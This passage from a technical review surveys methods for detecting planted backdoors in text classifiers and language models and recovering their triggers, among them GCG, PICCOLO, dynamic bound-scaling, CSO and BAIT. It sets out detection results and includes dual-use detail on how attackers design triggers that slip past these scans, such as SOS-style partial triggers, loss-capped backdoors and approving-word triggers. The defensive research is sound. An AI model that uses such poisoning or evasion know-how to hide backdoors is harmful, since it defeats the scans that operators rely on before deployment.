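The search can also use real strings throughout. The investigator starts with an arbitrary string and repeatedly replaces a token with one that lowers the loss. For a five-token string and a vocabulary of 150,000, each step allows about 750,000 single swaps, which is too many to run through a large model. The gradient is used to estimate how each swap would change the loss, for all of them at once.

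Let $e_{\text{old}}$ be the embedding of the current token, $e_{\text{new}}$ the embedding of a possible replacement, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $e_{\text{old}}$. The score of the swap is

$$s = (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot g.$$

This is the change in the loss that a straight-line approximation predicts. A negative score means that the loss should fall.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea for attacks that change single characters. For instance, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item made a classifier move the item from world news to science and technology. HotFlip represents each character as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and scores a change by subtracting the gradient entry for the old character from the entry for the new one. For tokens, this difference equals $s$ in the formula above. Multiplying a token's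 vector by the embedding table gives its embedding, so by the chain rule the gradient entry for token $v$ is $e_v \cdot g$. HotFlip looks for the largest score, to raise the loss for the correct label, while trigger inversion looks for the most negative one.

Scoring every swap takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. Ebrahimi and colleagues make $r$ changes with a beam search, which keeps the best $b$ strings at each stage and takes on the order of $br$ passes. Testing every swap directly would take about $brL|V|$ passes, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ is the size of the alphabet.

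The score is only an estimate, and it can be badly wrong. Suppose that embeddings consist of two numbers $(a,b)$ and that the loss is $(a-2)^2 + (b+0.5)^2$. The current token is at $(1,0)$, where the loss is 1.25 and the gradient is $(-2,1)$. Three replacements are available:

| Token | Embedding | Score | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | −2 | −1 |
| B | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 |
| C | (4, 1) | −5 | +5 |

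Token C has the best score. If the score were accurate, the loss would fall to −3.75, which is impossible for a sum of squares. Instead, it rises to 6.25. C lies in roughly the right direction but goes far past the lowest point, which the gradient at $(1,0)$ cannot show. Only token A lowers the loss, and an investigator will find it by shortlisting all three tokens and running the model on each instead of trusting the scores. Real tokens are usually far apart in embedding space, so such errors are common.

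In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used these swaps to search for one string that works on every input, which is the same task as trigger inversion. They chose a length and started with a string such as "the the the". At each step, they averaged the gradient over a batch of texts, used it to score the whole vocabulary at each position, and kept the best $k$ tokens for each. They then worked through the positions from left to right, using the true loss to decide which strings to keep. They also tried projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient and then moves to a real token, but it converged more slowly.

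Wallace and colleagues' models had no backdoors, but the search still found triggers that worked. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The search excluded words that express a sentiment, since it would otherwise have returned something obvious. Accuracy fell to 46% with a one-word trigger and to 13% with ten words. An investigator who searches a suspect model for a ten-token trigger should therefore expect a fairly low loss even if the model is clean.

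Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, uses the same score on language models that write free text. Attackers use GCG mainly to find a suffix that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at every position of the current string.
2. Score every token at every position and shortlist the tokens with the most negative scores for each position.
3. Pick a random selection of single-token swaps from the shortlists.
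4. Run the model on each resulting string and keep the one with the lowest true loss.

Wallace and colleagues go through the positions in order and can replace all the tokens in one pass. GCG compares swaps at different positions and makes only the best one at each step. If it tests 500 swaps, it runs the model on 500 strings instead of 750,000. The gradient only has to be accurate enough to get a useful swap into those 500, which is much easier than identifying the best swap.

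Since the current string always consists of real tokens, its attack success rate is known at every step and no final conversion can lower it. However, a search that swaps one token at a time can get stuck. For example, getting from "im van duty" to "im men sity" takes two swaps. If the intermediate strings "im men duty" and "im van sity" both have a higher loss than the starting string, neither swap will look worth making. Even when GCG reaches a low loss, the string it finds may not be the planted trigger. Bhasin and colleagues note that GCG and related methods struggled to recover planted triggers in recent competitions.

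*Patronus* reduces the problem of split words by combining the swap score with a 7,000-word list like PICCOLO's. It can replace a whole word of up to six tokens in a single swap. The search doesn't need a target label, so it works on encoders such as BERT before they are trained for a particular task. It looks for several triggers together, using a loss that is low when texts with the same candidate trigger have similar output vectors and texts with different triggers, or none, have dissimilar ones.

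This loss fits these backdoors well. In a backdoored BERT model, the output vectors of texts with the trigger had an average cosine similarity (1 means two vectors point in the same direction) of 0.99 with one another and 0.08 with those of clean texts. In a clean BERT model, adding the trigger hardly changed the output, and the vectors before and after had a similarity of 0.97. *Patronus* reports that the method found at least 98.3% of the backdoors across 15 models.

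### Searching without gradients for the input

Training a generator avoids the problem of discrete tokens because it optimizes the generator's weights instead of the trigger. In *T-Miner* (2021), Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues train a generator to rewrite text so that the suspect classifier changes its label, while keeping as much of the original as possible. They expect the words it adds to include all or part of the trigger, because an attacker adds the trigger and leaves most of the text unchanged.

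The generator learns from nonsense text, so the investigator needs no clean examples. T-Miner then keeps the added words that change the label of most inputs and checks whether any are outliers in the classifier's internal representation. It needs the second check because Azizi and colleagues also found strings that fooled clean classifiers on most inputs.

T-Miner had a reported accuracy of 98.75% on 1,100 models, with triggers of about one to four words. It often recovered only some of the trigger's words. The method is slow because it trains a generator for each suspect model, and the generator can only return words it has learned to insert.

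A simpler approach is to build the trigger one token at a time. The investigator tests every token on its own, keeps the one with the highest success rate, tests every token that could follow it, and so on. For three tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, this takes 450,000 tests instead of $3.4 \times 10^{15}$. At 1,000 tests a second, the search would take under eight minutes. It needs only the model's outputs.

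Greedy growth works if each part of the trigger has some effect by itself. In the seven-word example from Liu and colleagues, "discern" belongs to a working set of three words but isn't the best single word, so a greedy search discards it at the start. A beam search keeps several candidates at each length, but Liu and colleagues found it often failed for the same reason.

The SOS attack makes this failure much more likely by including training texts that contain only part of the trigger, with their correct labels. The model learns to respond only when all the trigger words are present, so finding one of them does not help a greedy search find the rest. Methods that optimize all the positions together are more likely to succeed. Shen and colleagues still reached an accuracy of 0.875 on SOS models, although they had to choose a looser threshold than for the other attacks.

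Bhasin and colleagues grow a string by letting the suspect model continue the text and looking for places where it gives the next token an unusually high probability, rather than by measuring whether the string activates the backdoor. They expect a model that has memorized a trigger and its response to predict them with probabilities close to 1.

Bhasin and colleagues start their search by giving the suspect model and a clean model the same start-of-text marker. They use the tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two models as starting points. From each of these, usually with a common token in front, the suspect model generates the most probable continuation. They keep a string if it contains a long enough run of tokens whose probabilities are all above a threshold. They measure the longest run because the probability of the whole string depends too much on its length, which they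 don't know. In a second version, a beam search makes the extra token in front unnecessary.

This method needs the output probabilities and the tokenizer, but not gradients or knowledge of the target. It works only if the model has learned to write the trigger as well as respond to it. One trigger in their data was "Ice formations in the Titlis glacier cave", and a model trained to predict every token of a text containing that phrase may well reproduce it. If the attacker trained the model only on the responses, there is little reason to expect this. Ordinary memorized text can also produce a long run of confident predictions, so each candidate still needs testing.

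### Detection results on classifiers

In the most extensive comparison, from 2022, Shen and colleagues tested about 1,550 classifiers from three rounds of TrojAI, roughly half of them backdoored. The classifiers classified sentiment, labelled names in a text or found the answer to a question in a passage. They used seven architectures, including BERT and GPT-2, and their triggers were single characters, words or short phrases. Every optimization method searched for ten tokens over 200 passes through 20 clean texts per class. Shen and colleagues set the detection threshold using a quarter of the training models. The table gives the accuracy on the test models, where guessing would score about 0.5.

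| Method | Sentiment | Names | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic bound-scaling | 0.954 | 0.916 | 0.905 |
| Universal adversarial triggers | 0.854 | 0.897 | 0.783 |
| ASCC | 0.766 | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.798 | 0.638 | 0.667 |
| T-Miner | 0.520 | not tested | not tested |

The genetic algorithm keeps a population of 300 strings, recombining and mutating the best ones. It took about 29 minutes per sentiment model, compared with a little over three minutes for dynamic bound-scaling and 51 minutes for T-Miner. Shen and colleagues ran the genetic algorithm and T-Miner on only some of the models.

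The result for universal adversarial triggers probably understates what token swaps can do. Shen and colleagues set $k$ to 1, so only the best-scoring token at each position reached the true-loss check, leaving almost no alternatives to compare. In the two-dimensional example above, this would select token C. Their plot of one search shows the loss jumping up and down, which they attribute to the poor estimate. The standard remedy is a longer shortlist, but even without one the method came within two percentage points on the names task.

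Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of about 0.91 for PICCOLO on the same 480 sentiment models. That is lower than the 0.954 for dynamic bound-scaling, but the two studies set their thresholds differently. Six researchers worked on both studies, so neither is an independent check on the other. PICCOLO was checked independently on TrojAI's leaderboard, where it came first in rounds 6 and 7.

Detecting a backdoor was easier than recovering its trigger words. PICCOLO ranked at least one trigger word among its ten most likely candidates for 16 of 24 backdoored models from the sixth round's training set. GBDA did so for 4 of the models, and T-Miner for none.

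T-Miner's accuracy was far below the 98.75% reported in its original paper when Liu and colleagues tested it on 200 of the sixth-round test models. It flagged 9 of the 100 backdoored models and 5 of the 100 clean ones. On 103 models from the original T-Miner study, it was right 88% of the time. Liu and colleagues say the 98.75% figure covered only some of those models, and that they could reproduce it on that subset. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from larger transformers and more complicated triggers.

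Dynamic bound-scaling also did well against two backdoors that don't use a fixed string. Its accuracy was 0.95 when the trigger was a type of sentence structure and 1.00 when it was a pattern of synonym substitutions. Liu and colleagues looked at why PICCOLO detected the same attacks and found that certain words, such as "when you" for the sentence structure, appeared far more often in the poisoned data than in the clean data. The models had learned these words as triggers, and PICCOLO's search found them, so detecting the attacks doesn't show that a token search can recover the patterns themselves. An attacker could remove this clue by keeping the word frequencies normal.

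Shen and colleagues also tested an attack that targets the assumption that a planted trigger has a very small loss. They trained backdoored models without reducing the loss on triggered texts any further once it reached a limit $\phi$. With $\phi = 0.5$, detection accuracy was still 0.80 to 0.85. With $\phi = 1$, it fell to between 0.55 and 0.65, not much better than chance, but the backdoor's success rate also fell to between 43% and 53%. They regard such an attack as ineffective, but that depends on the target, since a backdoor that inserts a vulnerability into code half the time could still do a lot of damage.

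### Choosing a search

What the investigator has to hand rules out some methods at once.

| Method | Access to the suspect model | Clean text | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic bound-scaling | Gradients | 20 texts per class | Models of known status to set the threshold; a clean model for sentiment tasks |
| PICCOLO | Gradients and internal vectors | Up to 20 texts per class | A word list; a clean model is optional |
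| Token swaps, including GCG | Gradients | A batch of prompts | A trigger length and a loss for the suspected behaviour |
| T-Miner | Full access | None | Time to train a generator for each model |
| Greedy growth by success rate | Outputs | A batch of prompts | A test for the suspected behaviour |
| Bhasin and colleagues | Output probabilities and tokenizer | None | A clean model |

Testing each token on its own is a sensible first step if the investigator can recognize the target behaviour. It takes little compute, can't get stuck in a local optimum, and shows which tokens have some effect by themselves. If several do, adding tokens greedily may be enough to complete the trigger.

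If no single token has any effect, the investigator needs a method that optimizes several positions together. Token swaps are the more natural choice when the aim is a string that demonstrably works, because every step produces an actual string that can be tested. A mixture can move through combinations that no sequence of single swaps would reach, which helps when the parts of a trigger work only together, but the search may never settle on real tokens. An investigator can also combine the two methods by using the leading tokens from a mixture as the starting string for GCG. Adding a word list helps if the trigger is likely to consist of ordinary words, but hinders the search if the trigger may be a code or a string of symbols.

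The classifier results favour mixtures, but they are weak evidence about current language models. The swap search in that comparison had almost no shortlist, and the vocabularies were much smaller than those of current models. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a ten-position mixture has 1.5 million scores to adjust, compared with about 305,000 for BERT.

The length of the trigger is harder to choose. Too few tokens may leave out part of what the backdoor requires, while too many make it easier to find a string that works on any model. Running the search at several lengths on both the suspect model and a clean one shows how much of the drop in loss comes from the extra tokens alone.

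## Telling a trigger apart from words that naturally favour the target

Adding "masterpiece" to a negative film review pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive", as it should, because the word is evidence of a positive review. A search for tokens that push reviews towards "positive" will therefore find many ordinary words, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

The investigator is looking for tokens that change the model's answer without being evidence for it. A planted trigger is more likely to be a neutral phrase than a word that naturally favours the target. Li and colleagues argue in *CSO-LLM* that an attacker has good reason to avoid a word like "magnificent", since it looks out of place in a negative review and a filter for surprising words can catch it.

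### How ordinary words hide the trigger

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Flan-T5-small to classify film reviews. They added "Tell me seriously." to negative reviews and labelled them positive, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The model then classified every negative test review containing the trigger as positive. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was 90.9%, compared with 92% for a model trained on clean data.

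Their basic measure of a candidate trigger $z$ is the margin score

$$M_t(z) = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\,\big[\,p(c_x\mid x,i,z) - p(t\mid x,i,z)\,\big].$$

Here $t$ is the suspected target class, $c_x$ is the correct class of the review $x$, and the mean covers the clean examples of every class except $t$. The prompt consists of the review, an instruction $i$ ("What is the sentiment of the review?") and the candidate. The score is 1 when the model assigns probability 1 to the correct class and −1 when it assigns probability 1 to the target, so a lower score means a stronger candidate.

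Li and colleagues scored each of the model's roughly 30,000 tokens on its own, with lower scores being stronger. For the target "positive", the strongest token was "Effective", at 0.241. The trigger word "seriously" scored 0.798 and ranked 830th. If the probabilities of the two classes sum to 1, "Effective" raises the average probability of "positive" to about 0.38, and "seriously" raises it to only about 0.10.

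The margin score also fails to identify the target class. In the backdoored model, the strongest token for "negative" was "bland", at 0.064, a better score than that of "Effective". An investigator who compared the two would wrongly conclude that the attacker's target was "negative". The clean model showed the same pattern, with "awful" at 0.084 and "loves" at 0.306.

Longer candidates don't solve the problem. The full trigger scores −0.988, close to the minimum, but ranks only 1,892nd among three-token strings. The top string, "rolls deeply eficient", scores −0.999. (Some of the model's tokens are misspelled fragments.) In the clean model, the three approving words "infectious thoroughly incontournable" score −0.997, a slightly stronger effect than the planted trigger has in the backdoored model.

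### Why a blacklist deletes the trigger

The investigator could exclude words that favour the target, as Wallace and colleagues did with sentiment words, but someone has to write the list, and most subjects have no complete one. To help build it, the investigator can give the model each token $z$ alone, record the probability $P(t \mid z)$ of the target class $t$, and exclude the tokens with the highest probabilities.

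The backdoored Flan-T5 model assigns "positive" a probability of at least 0.98 when the input is the trigger word "seriously" alone. Any cut-off on this probability low enough to remove most approving words would probably remove the trigger word too.

Excluding a fixed number of tokens works no better. "Seriously" ranks 521st by this probability, so the investigator can exclude at most 520 tokens without losing it. But 829 tokens rank above it by margin score. Even if all 520 excluded tokens were among those, 309 would still rank above it, and Li and colleagues' search keeps only the best 20 candidates at each length.

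### Penalizing movement towards the target class

Li and colleagues adapted their solution from work on image classifiers. Yang (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, observes that the trigger and the ordinary features of the class can both make a backdoor's target class look suspicious, while other classes have only their ordinary features. Suppressing those features during the search should therefore sharply reduce the suspicious signal for every class except the target. This method, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), can be added to many existing detectors.

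For text, Li and colleagues measure ordinary features using the model's internal activations. Let $\phi$ be the activation vector at the last token of the prompt, in a chosen layer. For a clean review $x$ from another class and a clean review $x'$ from the target class, they compare the change $u$ that the candidate causes with the direction $v$ from $x$ to $x'$. The penalty is the average cosine over all such pairs of reviews:

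$$C_t(z) = \operatorname*{mean}_{x,\,x'}\,\cos(u,v), \qquad u = \phi(x,i,z)-\phi(x,i), \quad v = \phi(x',i)-\phi(x,i).$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A word like "magnificent" makes a negative review look more like a positive one inside the model, so its cosine should be high. The trigger can change the answer without making the review look more positive in this way, so its cosine need not be high. The most common cosine values were slightly below zero for the full trigger and clearly positive for the strings with the highest margin scores.

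Starting the comparison at the review $x$ matters. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, with a negative review at $(10,0)$ and a positive one at $(10,4)$. Adding "masterpiece" moves the negative review to $(10,2)$, straight towards the positive one, so the cosine is 1. Adding a trigger moves it to $(12,0)$, at right angles to that direction, so the cosine is 0.

A simpler penalty, carried over directly from the image method, compares each change with the positive review's whole vector, $(10,4)$. This gives 0.37 for "masterpiece" and 0.93 for the trigger, when "masterpiece" should score higher. The 10 that both reviews share dominates the comparison, although it has nothing to do with sentiment.

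The combined score, which the search minimizes, is

$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda\, C_t(z), \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

With $\lambda = 50$, "seriously" moves up to second place and the approving words fall far down the ranking:

| Token | Margin score | Penalty | Rank by margin score | Rank by combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 1 | 2,354 |
| Handy | 0.405 | 0.224 | 4 | 860 |
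| empowered | 0.424 | 0.389 | 6 | 6,854 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 830 | 2 |

Li and colleagues call this effect implicit blacklisting, because nobody has to decide which words to exclude. The combined score is about 16.6 for "Effective" and 5.8 for "seriously". At this weight, the penalty almost entirely determines how single tokens rank, since a difference of more than 0.04 in the penalty outweighs any possible difference in the margin score.

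Some of the published ranks don't match the published scores. "Handy" has a combined score of 11.6 and "infectious" has 12.3, so "Handy" should rank higher. The gap between these words and "seriously" is too large for the mismatch to affect the main result.

### Two ways to search

The discrete version builds candidate triggers from real tokens. It ranks all single tokens by the combined score and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding every token to each of them in every order, and again keeps the best 20. It stops when adding another token improves the best score by less than 5%.

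The embedding version adds free vectors instead of tokens, one at a time, and adjusts each by gradient descent. The vectors needn't correspond to any text, so this version can detect a backdoor but can't recover its trigger. On Qwen3-0.6B with two classes, it took 20 minutes on one graphics card, while the discrete version took 1,400 minutes. Dynamic bound-scaling took 8 minutes.

Both versions use the combined score to search but only the margin score to decide whether the model has a backdoor. Because the penalty steers the search away from words typical of the target, extreme margin scores should be hard to reach on a clean model. With fewer than five classes, the test flags a model if the margin score for any class falls below −0.9. With five or more, it flags the model if the most extreme score is improbable given the scores of the other classes. In the discrete version, each class's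 score is the average over its five best candidates.

Li and colleagues plotted ten clean models and ten backdoored ones to illustrate how to choose the two-class threshold. The two groups were clearly separate, but an investigator with a single suspect model wouldn't have such a plot.

The investigator also has to choose the layer and the weight $\lambda$. Li and colleagues choose both using copies of the suspect model. They fine-tune ten copies on clean examples and plant a known backdoor, with the trigger "nb cf", in ten others. They pick the layer in which the known trigger has the most negative cosines, and the $\lambda$ that detects the most planted backdoors while flagging fewer than 10% of the clean copies. In the main experiments, this gave $\lambda = 30$ and a layer in the middle or later part of each Qwen model.

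If the suspect model already has a backdoor, the copies that count as clean in the practice procedure probably have it too. A setting that correctly flags them will then appear to raise false alarms.

### Detection results

Li and colleagues tested Flan-T5-small, Flan-T5-large, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on two tasks, sorting film-review sentences from SST-2 into two classes and sorting Yahoo questions into seven topics. The triggers were "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb". Some attacks gave the poisoned examples a false label, while clean-label attacks added the trigger only to examples that already belonged to the target class, so every label was correct. They also used a lower poisoning rate for some combinations of model and task. Each setting had ten backdoored models, and a detection counted only if the method named the correct target class.

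Adding up the results for each task gives the following totals:

| Method | SST-2: backdoors found | SST-2: clean models flagged | Yahoo: backdoors found | Yahoo: clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO, discrete | 259 of 280 | 3 of 40 | 189 of 200 | 2 of 40 |
| CSO, embedding | 239 of 280 | 4 of 40 | 173 of 200 | 6 of 40 |
| Margin score alone | 14 of 280 | 36 of 40 | 0 of 200 | 40 of 40 |
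| PICCOLO | 195 of 280 | 6 of 40 | 44 of 200 | 2 of 40 |
| Dynamic bound-scaling | 114 of 280 | 29 of 40 | 50 of 200 | 25 of 40 |

The most informative comparison is with the margin score alone, which uses the same discrete search without the penalty. That search flags nearly every clean model and, when it flags a backdoored one, almost always identifies the wrong class. In the four SST-2 settings with Flan-T5-small, the simpler penalty also did poorly on the phrase "Tell me seriously", detecting it in only one to three of the ten models.

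The discrete version's worst result was on Flan-T5-large, where it found 6 of 10 "mb" backdoors after clean-label poisoning at the lower rate. The embedding version found only 5 of 10 phrase backdoors in one clean-label setting with Qwen3-4B, and it flagged 3 of 10 clean Flan-T5-large models on the Yahoo task. Li and colleagues suspect that the embedding version does slightly worse overall because nothing keeps its vectors close to real tokens.

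Dynamic bound-scaling did much worse in these results than in its original study, where its accuracy was above 0.9. That study used a clean model to keep sentiment words out of the recovered triggers. In Li and colleagues' scenario, no clean model is available for the task. If they also ran dynamic bound-scaling without one, that would explain many of its false alarms.

### Recovering the planted phrase

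Li and colleagues measured trigger inversion by counting how many planted tokens appeared in the top candidate. The discrete version recovered 659 of 720 tokens, or about 92%, across all settings with "Tell me seriously". It recovered 351 of 360 when the poisoned examples had false labels, but only 308 of 360 after clean-label poisoning. Its lowest result in any setting was 22 of 30. It found "mb" in at least 8 of 10 models in every setting.

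The other methods recovered much less of the phrase. In any one setting, dynamic bound-scaling recovered at most 3 of 30 tokens, PICCOLO at most 6, and universal adversarial triggers, the token-swap search by Wallace and colleagues, at most 14. The simpler penalty recovered up to 18. Several methods could find the single token "mb" on some models, so the main advantage of the CSO search is recovering the longer trigger.

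These token counts don't show how often the method recovered the complete phrase, except in the 10 of 24 settings where it found all 30 tokens. The comparison results also seem to contain a copying error, because the rows for the margin score alone and the simpler penalty are identical in three tables that cover different models or tasks. The error doesn't affect the figures for the CSO search itself, but it makes the size of the improvement less certain.

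### A trigger made of approving words

An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that it will exclude. Li and colleagues planted "magnificent" in ten Qwen3-0.6B models and "fabulous magnificent" in ten others, all with the target "positive". Both triggers had a 100% success rate. The discrete search found all ten "magnificent" backdoors and the embedding search found eight, but neither found any of the "fabulous magnificent" ones.

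Li and colleagues reply that the stronger attack is easier to notice in use. They tried 20 other positive words, such as "outstanding" and "delightful", as triggers. These words had a median success rate of 0.42 in the "fabulous magnificent" models, compared with 0.13 in models with the "Tell me seriously" backdoor. ONION, a filter that removes words that are improbable according to a language model, also removed both trigger words, but it lowered accuracy on clean text by 4%.

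This is a reasonable defence if the operator runs such a filter, but it doesn't help someone who relies on the scan to certify a model before deployment. ONION has the opposite weakness to the scan, since it detects "mb" but misses "Tell me seriously", so using both works better than using either alone.

### What changed from the 2025 version

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, from September 2025, used a cruder penalty together with a blacklist. Li and colleagues removed tokens that Flan-T5-small strongly associated with either class before fine-tuning, which excluded 3,088 tokens for "positive" and 3,028 for "negative". The original model had not been trained on the poisoned reviews, so "seriously" was not removed. Some approving words in other languages also remained, such as the Romanian "sănătos" (healthy).

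The 2025 penalty measured how closely the model's activations on the candidate alone resembled its activations on clean examples from the target class. The 2026 penalty measures the candidate's effect on a review, which is closer to how a trigger works.

The earlier experiments covered only five clean and five backdoored copies of Flan-T5-small, and all the backdoored copies had the same trigger. "Seriously" was among the top five single tokens in every backdoored model. The full phrase ranked first in one model with clean-label poisoning, but in the model with 0.5% false-label poisoning it ranked second to "Overall some treat". The detection scores separated the backdoored models from the clean ones, but Li and colleagues hadn't fixed a threshold in advance. The 2026 results are therefore much stronger evidence that the approach works.

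### Whether earlier methods had recovered planted triggers

Li and colleagues go too far in the 2026 paper when they claim both that none of the earlier inversion methods they review had been shown to find planted triggers and that none of the papers on those methods discusses words typical of the target class.

Liu and colleagues report that PICCOLO's word-level search recovered the planted trigger "immensity", and they counted how often a planted word ranked near the top of PICCOLO's list. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* describes a search that found the planted trigger of a question-answering model. But neither study reports how often its method recovered complete triggers across many models, and Liu and colleagues say that PICCOLO doesn't aim to recover complete triggers.

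Both studies also used a clean model to deal with natural words. PICCOLO has an optional loss term that penalizes candidates that also change a clean model's answer. A word like "masterpiece" affects both the clean model and the backdoored one, while the planted trigger should affect only the backdoored one. In the 2025 version of their paper, Li and colleagues acknowledged that the dynamic bound-scaling study mentions the problem in an appendix, but they left this out of the 2026 version.

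Li and colleagues object that an investigator who has a clean model for the task could simply use it instead of the suspect one. The objection is strong if the two models are equally good, but a smaller or less accurate clean model could still be useful for comparison.

T-Miner, which neither version discusses, comes closest to the CSO idea. Azizi and colleagues check for outliers by comparing the candidates with random phrases that the suspect model assigns to the target class. A naturally effective phrase should blend in with these, while a trigger should stand out. T-Miner applies this test after generating candidates, whereas CSO uses its penalty to guide the search.

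*Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a different constraint that favours strings a language model scores as fluent. On one TrojAI model, its search ended near the planted trigger, while dynamic bound-scaling ended far from it. This constraint could steer a search towards "Tell me seriously" over "rolls deeply eficient", but it wouldn't exclude "a beautiful masterpiece".

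What Li and colleagues add is a count of recovered tokens across hundreds of models, obtained without a clean model for the task.

### Limits of the method

The 2026 method treats the language model as a classifier with single-token answers. Li and colleagues expect it to extend to a fixed list of longer answers, because the investigator can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in each answer. They consider free text much harder. The penalty needs clean examples of the target class to define a direction, and an investigator who doesn't know the target behaviour can't collect them.

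Even for classifiers, the investigator needs clean examples of every class. The experiments used 50 clean samples, which are easy to collect for film reviews but could be harder to collect for a specialized task.

The experiments also tested very few triggers, all of them fixed strings of at most three tokens. The search on Qwen models covered only about 58,000 English-text tokens out of more than 150,000. Li and colleagues argue that a trigger in another script would be conspicuous in an English task, but that wouldn't protect a multilingual system.

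The discrete search also needs part of the trigger to score well before the rest is in place. The trigger word "Seriously" scored well, even though it rarely changed the answer by itself. An attacker could prevent this by training the model to ignore incomplete triggers, as in the SOS attack, but Li and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

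## Recovering triggers from models that write free text

Neural Cleanse runs one search per label, which works because a classifier has a short list of labels. A model that writes free text can have any text as its target. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$ possible targets of exactly seven tokens, so an investigator can't try them all. The investigator can't leave the target out either, because the loss in a trigger search measures how close the model's output is to the target.

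Hughes and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the investigator knows which behaviour to look for. Two other methods don't require that knowledge. BAIT recovers the target without trying to recover the trigger. A scanner from Microsoft gets the model to reproduce some of its training examples and looks for the trigger in them.

### Searching for the trigger and target together

An investigator could look for a string that makes the model give the same answer to every prompt, whatever that answer is. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, tried this before turning to their own method. (Guangyu Shen also led the study of dynamic bound-scaling.) The search builds the target one token at a time. Once it has chosen the target tokens $\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_{t-1}$, it adjusts the candidate trigger $b$ to minimize

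$$L_t(b) = \sum_{i\neq j} \mathrm{KL}\big(P_i \,\|\, P_j\big) \;-\; \sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} \log p_\theta(\hat a_k \mid x_i \oplus b,\, \hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_{k-1}).$$

$P_i$ is the model's probability distribution for the next token after the prompt $x_i$ with $b$ inserted. The KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, so the first sum is small when every prompt leads to the same next token. The second part keeps the tokens chosen so far probable. The token with the highest average probability then becomes $\hat a_t$.

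Shen and colleagues tested this on a Llama-2-7B model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a target sentence that condones animal cruelty. They tried to minimize the loss with four token searches, including GCG and dynamic bound-scaling. After 1,000 steps, all four had a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the planted trigger and target. The loss fluctuated, especially when the search moved on to a new target token, probably because changing the trigger to fit the new token can raise the loss on earlier ones.

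### Why the first token of a target gives away the rest

A language model generates each token of its answer from the prompt and the answer so far. Every poisoned training answer contains the target's tokens in the same order, so the model learns both to produce the target when it sees the trigger and to follow each target token with the next. If an investigator starts the answer with the target's first token, the model should often complete the target without the trigger in the prompt.

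Shen and colleagues turn this into an approximate lower bound. Let $a_1,\dots,a_m$ be the target and $Q(t)$ the average probability, over many prompts, that the model writes $a_t$ after $a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}$. Then

$$Q(t) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}, \qquad 2 \le t \le m.$$

The poisoning rate is $\varepsilon$, and the vocabulary size is $|V|$. The average probability of the whole target when the trigger is present is $\alpha$, and the average probability of the correct answer to a clean training prompt is $\beta$.

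The bound comes from applying Bayes' rule to the probability that an answer starting with $a_1$ belongs to a poisoned example. For a Llama-3-8B model with 1% poisoning, Shen and colleagues give $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$ and $m = 10$. The first term of the denominator is close to 0.01 and the second is about 0.0000013, because the bound assumes that a clean answer almost never starts with the target's first token. The poisoning rate therefore nearly cancels, leaving about $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. This falls from 0.94 for the second token to 0.78 for the tenth, so even 1% poisoning should make the target highly predictable.

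Two of the assumptions look weak. The bound assumes that the probability of a wrong first token is spread evenly over the vocabulary, but many ordinary answers start with "We" or "I". If 1% of clean answers start with the target's first token and 1% of the examples are poisoned, only about half of the answers that start this way come from poisoned examples, and the bound falls by about half.

The proof also assumes that the trigger is present with probability $\varepsilon$ even after the prompt is fixed. But a fixed prompt either contains the trigger or doesn't, and a model could learn to check for it before writing each target token. Ordinary poisoning does little to train this check, because the training data never contain a clean prompt followed by the start of the target. The formula therefore helps explain why the effect is plausible but doesn't guarantee it. In four poisoned models,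 the measured probabilities matched the formula closely where the backdoor was strong and less closely where it was weaker.

### The BAIT scan

The investigator needs a small set of clean prompts, 20 by default, and the model's output probabilities. The scan goes through the vocabulary as follows:

1. Put one token at the start of the answer to every prompt.
2. Average the resulting next-token distributions and compute the entropy of the average. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it.
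3. If the entropy is 1.0 or more, give up on this starting token. If it is 0.5 or less, add the most probable token to the answer. In between, try each of the five most probable tokens and add the one after which the next token is most predictable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens.

Each completed string $\hat a$ then receives a Q-score, the average probability of its tokens after the first:

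$$Q(\hat a) = \operatorname*{mean}_{2\le t\le m}\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; p_\theta(\hat a_t \mid x, \hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_{t-1}).$$

The scan flags the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

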